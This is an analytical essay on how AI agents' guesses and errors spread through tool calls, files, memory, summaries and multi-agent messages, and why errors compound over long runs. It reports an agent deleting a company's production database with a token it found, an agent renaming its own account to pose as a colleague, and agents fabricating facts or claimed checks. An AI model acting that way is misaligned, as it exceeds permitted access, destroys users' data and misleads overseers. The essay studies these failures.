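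Qwen3-32B allows a neater comparison because it can run with or without reasoning. Averaged over the three sets of questions, it recovered from errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time without reasoning, 79% with "Wait" appended, and 89% with reasoning switched on, so it already had the ability to correct them.

Tsui also compared two small models' activations when an error was presented as their own and when it was presented as a user's. Subtracting this difference from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the error raised its accuracy on word problems from 2% to 26%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Appending "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

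All of this evidence comes from planted errors, and that favours the habit explanation. A planted error is usually one the model wouldn't have made, so the model is likely to have the knowledge to correct it. Its own errors are different, because they come from exactly the places where its knowledge or reasoning was weak. (Inserted text may also behave differently for another reason, since G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models continue their own text with a third to a quarter of the entropy they show on other text.)

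Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and presented them as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of mistakes the models knew enough to catch. Some of the corrections may have come from luck on a second attempt rather than from attributing the mistakes to a user. A lack of ability could therefore explain most of the errors that models of this size leave uncorrected in real use.

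*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) found a similar limit in reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models were much worse at judging whether a piece of reasoning had solved a problem correctly than at solving the same problem themselves. When the researchers inserted flawed reasoning into the models' own thoughts, accuracy dropped sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" recovered a good part of the loss but left the models far below their normal accuracy.

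*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct, while weaker models make shallow errors that they can easily fix. This is only a hypothesis, but it would make sense if stronger models no longer make the mistakes that a second look would catch.

Neither explanation fully fits the guess about the storage buckets, because the model can't check that guess by thinking again, as it can with 5 × 16. It can only notice that nothing supports the guess and then read the labels. A habit of questioning its own statements would help it do this, but only if the agent then acts on what it finds, and agents in real runs sometimes ignore contrary evidence.

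### A prompt to reconsider

Appending "Wait" is the easiest remedy to apply, since a harness can do it without any training. The two papers together suggest that it helps most when the model would otherwise stop, and less when the model already has instructions to check its work.

Warning Qwen2.5-72B about possible errors worked less well than asking it to identify them. When Chen and colleagues explicitly told the model to identify wrong results, it found the planted error in 17% of cases. When they instead told it that its previous thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell to 3%, and a warning about its arithmetic brought it to 0%. Telling the model to restate its intermediate results and then verify them raised the rate only to 23%. The warnings may have done worse partly because they didn't ask the model to identify wrong results.

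Established procedures for self-correction also had mixed results. In a separate batch of runs, Qwen2.5-72B identified the error in 30% of cases after the plain audit request and 80% with the memory entry. Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and revises its solution, reached 7%. Chain-of-Verification, in which it writes and answers its own checking questions, reached 10%, and Reflexion, in which it reflects and retries, reached 47%. Chen and colleagues report that Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, despite their low scores, tended to reach the right result without mentioning the false claim.

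An agent can't yet use relabelling on its own. The researchers knew which claim was false because they had planted it, but a harness would first need a way to pick out suspicious claims. It would sometimes pick true ones, and Chen and colleagues didn't test how often a model wrongly rejects a true claim that is presented to it as a memory.

### Review in a separate session

Another option is to give the finished work to the same model in a new session, without the conversation that produced it, so that it looks like someone else's. Some evidence suggests that this helps with a model's real mistakes as well as planted ones. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models' ratings of their own code separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, but only 0.89 to 0.92 in the conversation where they had written the code.

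*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) measured the effect on how well a model finds specific errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions, three times each. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported problems that match a planted error with the share of planted errors found.

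| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with the finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request as well | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after the first | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. That result came from the first of the three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song later withdrew most of the claim, after also excluding one run of single same-session reviews because its records might not have been genuine model output. Only the difference between the new session and the second review in the same session remains statistically significant.

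A second review therefore seems to work better in a new session than in the original one, but these data don't show that it beats a single review in the original session. Even the advantage over a second same-session review is uncertain, because the new-session reviews were in English and the same-session ones in Korean. The experiment is also a weak test of the blind spot, because separate sessions had planted the errors, so even the same-session reviewer wasn't checking its own mistakes. The model missed more than 70% of the errors in both cases.

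Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), added reviewers from other developers. One new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by Claude. Those figures come from the most favourable run, but the mixed pairs found more across all runs (45 to 57%, against 30 to 43%). GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

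### Resistance to outside claims

Relabelling works because models are more critical of claims that come from outside. Chen and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-72B arithmetic problems it had previously solved correctly, this time with a false claim inserted. The model adopted the claim in its final answer in 83% of cases when it appeared among the model's own thoughts, compared with at most 3% when the same claim came from a user, a tool or a memory entry.

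One added instruction removed most of this resistance. When the researchers told the model to treat the memory entry as true and not to verify it, adoption rose from 3% (one wrong answer in 30 cases) to 70% (21 wrong answers). Telling the model to verify the entry first left the rate at 3%.

The instruction is artificial, but a harness could easily create the same situation. For example, it might save the agent's guess, "The staging bucket is bucket-a", to a memory file and use a system prompt that tells the agent to rely on that file. The guess would then reach the next session as an outside claim. The agent might normally question such a claim, but the system prompt would instruct it not to.

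## How does a guess spread beyond the text?

Besides saving a guess to a memory file, an agent can use it in a command, build it into code, include it in a summary or pass it to another agent. Each step drops some of the surrounding text that might have shown it was a guess, and some steps are hard to reverse.

### Tracing errors through 95 failed runs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Wang and colleagues traced how errors spread in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task and send each other messages. Two of the systems produced 88 of these runs while attempting research questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark. In Magentic-One (29 runs), an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent (59 runs), a manager assembles a team of experts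 for each question.

For each of the 88 runs, the study identifies the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. This fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failing output came after a median of another 67% of the run. The early fault may not have settled the outcome by itself.

In 42% of the 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% began with a fabrication, which is closest to the guess about the buckets. In these runs, an agent stated a fact it had never obtained, claimed a check it had never made, or passed a tool a placeholder such as YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY and the tool reported success. Fabrications started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of the Magentic-One failures, so the overall share depends heavily on the mix of systems.

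The language model Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. Wang and colleagues compared its results with existing human labels for the 88 runs. Each label marks the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the fault at the same step in 45% of runs and within one step in 59%. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11.

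Many of the runs were short, which makes agreement easier. CaptainAgent runs had a median of nine steps, and two random picks from nine steps land within one step of each other 31% of the time. Claude's labels and the human labels were within one step of each other in 66% of those runs. The comparison also covers only the location of the fault. Wang and colleagues have no human agreement figure for the other labels, such as whether a fault was a fabrication, and they expect that a human check might change some of those labels.

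Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic objection to studies of this kind in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Someone labeling a finished transcript can't tell whether an event caused the failure or merely accompanied it. To find out, researchers would have to resample the run with only the suspected cause changed. The 95 runs are therefore good evidence of where errors appear but weaker evidence of what those errors caused.

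### Tool calls

In a tool call, a guess appears only as arguments. The result can then make the guess look better supported, even though it shows only that the call worked, as the report of deleted objects did in the bucket example.

Wang and colleagues give an example from a run outside their sample. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied.

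The agent believed that Alex had received the question. It had sent a message, and silence is normal from a colleague who hasn't answered yet, so waiting never exposed the error. Two observations in the run were evidence of the mistake, but the agent reacted to neither.

Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and messaging the colleague, changed anything outside its own context. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would remove its false belief, but the account would keep its new name and the colleague would still have a puzzling message.

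A missing reply can also force an agent to guess. If a call times out, the agent doesn't know whether it took effect, and retrying may repeat the action. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks that measure this. In UndoBench, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a write that was still in progress, or that had arrived twice, in 56 to 74% of episodes. Attaching a unique key to every write, which lets the receiving service recognize a repeat, cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. However, a key computed from the request itself may fail because the model rewrites the request each time and may word it differently.

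### Files

A file can preserve the result of a guess long after the agent's reasoning is gone. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents build on their own earlier work. It arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long. The fixes within each chain touch overlapping code.

In one condition, the agent started work on each bug from a repository that contained the project's real fixes for the earlier bugs. In another, it started from the code left by its own earlier attempts. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the context, the success rate per bug was 58.9% in the first condition and 36.5% in the second. In a third condition, the agent also kept its conversation from the earlier bugs, and its success rate was 36.9%.

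The table breaks this down by position in the three-bug chains. It averages the rates that Jin and colleagues report for each model.

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's real earlier fixes | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| The agent's own earlier edits | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |
| The agent's own edits and conversation | 55.4% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

When the earlier fixes were correct, success rose along the chain, so later bugs weren't harder in themselves. The overall decline in success is close to what would happen if an agent could solve a bug only after solving every earlier one. Agents would then solve 35% of second bugs (55.8% of 62.8%) and about 23% of third bugs. The dependence isn't quite that strict, because agents solved some later bugs after an earlier failure. Still, much of the decline may come from fixes that failed outright, and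 less from hidden flaws in fixes that seemed to work.

To find out how earlier mistakes cause later failures, Jin and colleagues examined later bugs that a model fixed when it started from the correct repository but not when it started from its own. These made up 48% of later failures in the configuration that kept the full history. Where they could trace the failure to a single shared file, earlier fixes that had changed too little outnumbered the others by about nine to one. In one chain, the real fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A later edit was correct but failed its test because the supporting changes were missing. The first fix had depended on the unstated premise that the bug report named every relevant file.

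That premise was arguably reasonable, and the agent may have met every requirement in the report. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests require behavior nobody could infer from the earlier reports, though they think this affects only a small portion of failures. Some of the failures behind the 22-percentage-point fall therefore don't reflect a mistake by the agent.

Keeping the conversation noticeably helped only GPT-5.5, raising its average from 42.2% to 46.8%. An agent that remembers why it made an edit still has to notice the edit was wrong and repair the code.

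### Stored memory

An agent's memory can persist after the conversation ends and after the facts it describes have changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect when a stored fact stops being true. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. If the user then asks for a commuting plan, the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling.

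The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it outright. The researchers tested each with three prompts: a question about whether the old fact still held, a request that wrongly assumed it did, and a request that didn't mention the change but whose answer depended on it. The best model got 55.2% right overall. Systems often retrieved the newer remark but still acted on the old one.

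Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one scenario, the assistant is expected to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland because dry heat drove a scorpion indoors and into the user's boot. An assistant might reasonably ask first. But evidence against a saved guess is often just as indirect. If the memory file states that bucket-a is the staging bucket, a list of its files that includes customers' names suggests the entry is wrong, but the reader has to make that inference.

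### Summaries

When the context grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary written by a model. If an agent wrote, "I'll assume the staging bucket is bucket-a, since it comes first," the summary might keep only "Staging bucket: bucket-a." Wang and colleagues warn of summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified" in this way. The agent then can't look up how tentative the statement was unless the harness has saved the original text elsewhere.

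Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how summaries affect what an agent does next in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The agent can query an app again at any time, so it can usually recover a fact missing from the summary.

The researchers rebuilt the state of the apps at 590 points where the harness had written a summary, then let the model MiniMax-M3 continue for up to five actions. Some continuations started from the summary and others from the fuller context before it. The first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail with an error when the model started from the summary. From the second action on, those continuations also repeated more of the agent's earlier calls.

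A separate test measured how strongly recent events still influenced the next action. The researchers sampled many possible next actions and calculated how far their distribution was from the one under the full history, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.149 when the recent events stayed in the context word for word, 0.233 when they appeared only in a summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, the summary preserved about 40% of the recent events' influence.

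Summaries also made success less repeatable. Without them, MiniMax-M3 solved 94.0% of 168 test tasks in at least one of two runs and 77.4% in both. With summaries written according to instructions from OpenClaw, an agent framework, these figures fell to 83.3% and 59.5%. The researchers then revised the instructions using examples of summaries that had led to more or fewer failed and repeated actions, which raised the figures to 86.9% and 67.3%.

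Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Min and colleagues rebuilt each state by replaying the recorded actions, without measuring whether the result matched the original. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test on another benchmark, restored copies that looked identical to the original could still behave differently, because the saved state omitted the position in a sequence of random numbers. Min and colleagues used the same replay procedure for both kinds of context, so mismatches probably added noise to their comparison and are unlikely to explain the difference.

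The harm could build up over many summaries or come from a few bad ones. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by having agents continue nine times from each of 197 summaries and nine times from the context it replaced. The rest of the run was longer with 151 of the summaries, but only 12 added more than five steps. Eleven lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. If every continuation were a coin flip, chance would produce about three drops that large, so most of the 11 are probably real.

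Most summaries in AppWorld therefore add a few steps to the agent's run, while an occasional one ruins it. The extra steps suggest that agents often notice something is missing and look it up again. When a summary states a guess as fact, however, nothing seems to be missing. The August experiment would hardly detect the guess either. An agent that read "Staging bucket: bucket-a" and emptied the wrong bucket would trigger no error and repeat no call, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss such silent errors.

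### Messages between agents

An agent that receives a message may never have seen the evidence behind it. In 10 of the 95 failed runs, all by CaptainAgent teams, the fault was already in the assignment. The manager gave its experts a garbled description of the task, or a different task, and they worked on that. Checking their work against the assignment wouldn't have revealed the error, because only the manager had the user's original question.

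How a team is connected affects whether such errors are noticed. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that introduced faults into agents' messages over 29,000 executions. Flat teams kept a 53% success rate, while teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy kept about 3%. In the flat teams, the correct information could still reach an agent by another path. In 21% of the failures, there was no sign of the fault when it occurred.

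Software can introduce a false statement too. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 58 Magentic-One runs in the public collection and found that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

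These crashes also affect the main study, since 55% of its Magentic-One runs ended with such an answer. Some of those runs might have recovered from their earlier faults if the filter hadn't stopped them.

### Ignored evidence and failed responses

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. One agent, checking a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

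The 88% suggests that agents could have avoided many failures with information they already had. It doesn't estimate how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures and leaves out runs in which an agent noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded.

An agent, a tool or a verifier raised a warning in 29 runs (31%). No response fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. But the study traced only faults whose consequences reached the final failure, so it would rarely include one that the agents had fully corrected.

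Typically, an orchestrator noticed that the team was going in circles and wrote a new plan. The plan gave the agents something else to do next but didn't correct their false belief, so they went in circles again in another way.

Restoring an earlier state has a similar weakness. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to state that the agents shared.

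### Controls that might have reached the error

For each run, Claude also judged which of 11 kinds of control could have detected the error and reached the affected state, and which was the most direct. The table shows the results for eight of these controls.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
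| Goals and limits fixed at the start of the task | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for each stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% | 0 runs |

Checkpoints do badly here because they can't detect errors. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 runs, but something else has to determine whether the agent should go back and to which point. Recorded sources were most often the direct control, mainly because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected many of the fabrications.

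These are judgements about transcripts, and Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any agent with a control in place. The figure for an independent judge is probably the most optimistic, because it assumes that the judge would recognize the contrary evidence after reading it. In Song's experiment, Claude missed more than 70% of planted errors even when reviewing the work in a new session.

### A deleted production database

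The 95 runs took place in test environments, and none affected an outside system. A coding agent did cause damage outside a test at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on April 24, 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway.

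Jer Crane, the company's founder, published a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Futurism, the agent ran into a simple credential problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Futurism cautions that Crane relied heavily on the agent's own explanation of what went wrong, which is weak evidence of why it made that decision.

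On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found an access token stored on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The deletion made sense as a fix for a credential problem only if the volume was expendable, and checking its contents would have shown that it wasn't. The command included the volume's ID but not the agent's assumption about what the volume was. Railway's software received a valid token and a valid request, so it treated the command like any other.

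Users could recover a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through Railway's website. But the agent used the programming interface, where, Tom's Hardware reports, deletion was immediate and users could not undo it. Railway recovered the data anyway, and has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

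## Do errors compound as a run gets longer?

A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and more time to build on one. The simplest model of long runs counts only the chances. It assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error. The probability of getting through t steps is then

P(success) = pᵗ

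The agent's horizon H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 steps if p is 0.999. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same assumptions to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the formula. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

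### Steps that share a premise

Steps aren't independent when they depend on the same guess. Suppose an agent has to take 20 steps, each 99% reliable, and all of them depend on a guess that has a 60% chance of being right, like the one about the storage buckets.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the guess | 0.6 × 0.99²⁰ | 49% |
| Acts on the guess and executes every step perfectly | 0.6 × 1²⁰ | 60% |
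| Confirms or corrects the guess first | 0.99²⁰ | 82% |

Checking the guess adds 33 percentage points, three times as much as perfect execution would. If the check were a step that failed 1% of the time, the success rate would still be 81%.

Guessing the bucket, instead of knowing the right one, also cuts the number of steps the agent can take before its success rate falls to 50% from 69 to 18. An agent that guesses cannot reach an 80% success rate on a run of any length, however reliable its steps are.

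On the other hand, treating these steps as independent would greatly underestimate how often the agent completes a run. Averaged over many runs, each of the 20 steps succeeds 59% of the time, because it needs both the right guess and correct execution. If the steps were independent, the agent would complete about one run in 33,000. It completes almost half, because most of its errors fall in the same runs.

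### Self-conditioning

The simple model also assumes that p stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a language model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without reasoning first.

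The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts. The researchers also measured turn accuracy, the share of turns in which a model updates its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. Turn accuracy fell as the task went on, whereas under the simple model it would have stayed flat.

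The longer context might have made the task harder for the models, or their earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

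The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a pattern of mistakes. A wrong total at turn 40 doesn't require a wrong addition at turn 41, so this effect differs from snowballing within one answer, where a model makes further false claims to support the first.

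An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process and number each record in a long series, again without reasoning. Left alone, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly, so the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each new record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

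Many premises in an agent's run probably behave like this counter. The agent that picked the wrong bucket can destroy the data without making a second mistake, just by carrying out the rest of the task correctly on that bucket.

### Models that reason before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer to those answers, and the context no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. Showing a non-thinking model only its most recent turns also helped. Asking models to recheck their previous total worked less well. It used up the context faster, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

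The user has supplied every word in this task, so a model can ignore its earlier totals and add up the numbers again. Recalculating wouldn't help with the guess about the buckets.

*Contextual Drag* is a harder test because the models were given entire wrong solutions instead of wrong totals. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong drafts and told them to check each draft before writing a new solution. The table shows the average accuracy of five of these models over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

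| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

Thinking doesn't always protect a model from errors in its context. Qwen3-32B lost 16 points here, although thinking models from the same family had shown no self-conditioning in the running-sum task. This is probably because a wrong solution gives the model a method to imitate, which a wrong total doesn't. Some of the open models also solved these problems only some of the time, so a bad draft could easily turn a success into a failure. The two strongest models lost only 2 to 3 points, and both are older than today's leading models.

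The evidence from agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found that the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). One shopping agent endlessly reworded its search and paged through irrelevant results. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try. Telling that apart from self-conditioning would require replacing the agent's history, as in the running-sum experiment.

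### Length without earlier mistakes

A long task can be harder from the beginning, before the model has made any mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, let Qwen3-8B reason before answering chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. In 800 runs of each kind, the model got the first 24 steps right 697 times when the chain ended there and 573 times when it continued. The gap was larger for gpt-oss-20b with chains of 48 and 96 steps. For Qwen3-8B, most of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

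The risk of error also rose within the longer chains. If the second half of each 48-step chain had been no riskier than the first, the share of runs in which Qwen3-8B got every step right would have been about 50 percentage points higher.

Even a slight rise in the error rate with each step shortens the horizon a great deal. At a constant error rate of 0.1%, the 50% horizon is 693 steps, but if the rate starts there and grows by 0.01 percentage points per step, the horizon is about 108. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a linear increase of this kind, though it estimates the increase from overall accuracy at different lengths, not from the errors at each step. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on repetitive tasks dropped sharply after roughly 10 to 300 items, faster than it would if errors were independent. In *A Model of Errors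 in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute failures on such tasks to small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, which add up until they cross a threshold and the model picks a wrong token.

### Recovery

In all these experiments, the model works through a fixed series of items and gets no outside feedback on its mistakes. Agents get error messages, test results and other feedback, so they have more chances to recover, which changes how errors compound.

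Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of getting back. Over a long run, it will be on track about 91% of the time (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01)), and making the run even longer won't lower that figure. If the agent couldn't recover, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be 0.004%.

If the agent can't undo one in ten of its errors, its chance of being on track once again falls toward zero, but much more slowly, reaching 50% after about 660 steps instead of 69. In this model, the feasible length of a run depends mainly on how often the agent makes an error it can't undo, and much less on how often it makes errors overall.

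### A few decisive tokens

Another objection to inevitable compounding is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens. e_non, the error rate on all other tokens, is much lower and approaches zero as the context grows. If each of 1,000 tokens had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the text would be correct 0.004% of the time. If only 20 of them had that chance, it would be correct 82% of the time.

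How much this helps with very long texts depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows. Arbuzov and colleagues cite studies that put the share of key tokens at 5 to 10%. If the share stays at 9%, a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens and is correct 40% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens has 900 and is correct only 0.01% of the time. The decay is slower but still exponential, and it stays exponential unless k grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. They propose that it does, arguing that even a long argument needs a limited number of critical decisions, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The 5 to 10% figure is also an indirect guide, because the studies behind it mostly looked for tokens that depend on distant text, and such a token may not affect whether a task succeeds.

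The idea fits the bucket example, where the outcome depends on one name and not on hundreds of other tokens. But the decisive choices may be the ones that models find hardest. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on forks in long tasks and found that their accuracy was lower, on average, when the consequences of a choice took longer to appear. Extra reasoning barely helped. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by only 2.2 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 0.2 points. The models already reasoned longest at the hardest forks, but the evidence that would have settled the choice appeared only later in the task.

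### Agents can complete longer tasks

The strongest practical argument against a fixed limit is that agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a year or two ago. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, measures this for software tasks. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

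GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 only two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

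The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change their lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Longer horizons are consistent with the simple model, which predicts them whenever steps become more reliable. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the model to METR's data by assuming that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. On that assumption, the risk was about 0.5% per minute for GPT-5 and 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent's 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and its 80% horizon should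 be about a third as long.

METR's repeated runs fit this picture less well. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every such task were a coin flip, all six runs of a task would end the same way only about 3% of the time. So GPT-5's failures at this length came largely from particular tasks it couldn't do, and only partly from accumulated random slips. The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder outside that range.

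In 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure at each step and the other half 0.5%. The average risk at the first step is 2.75%. After 50 steps, most runs of the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among the surviving runs is only 0.9%, though the risk within each task hasn't changed. A guess made at the start can have the same effect, because as the runs that guessed wrong fail, the remaining runs look increasingly reliable.

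### Belief traps

Some agents get stuck because a wrong belief shapes what they ask next. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, studied tasks in which an agent must gather information by asking questions. In one puzzle, a man watches someone who looks exactly like him being executed for a murder that the man himself committed. An agent asks whether the executed man was his identical twin, is told yes, and then rephrases the same question. Asking whether he framed his twin would have been more useful.

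To define a trap, Zou and colleagues measure how far the agent is from the truth. If b is the agent's belief and b(s*) the probability it gives to the true answer s*, the distance is

Ψ(b) = −log b(s*)

Ψ is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth and grows as the agent considers the truth less likely. A belief trap is a set of beliefs that the agent never leaves once it enters, and in which Ψ doesn't fall on average from one step to the next.

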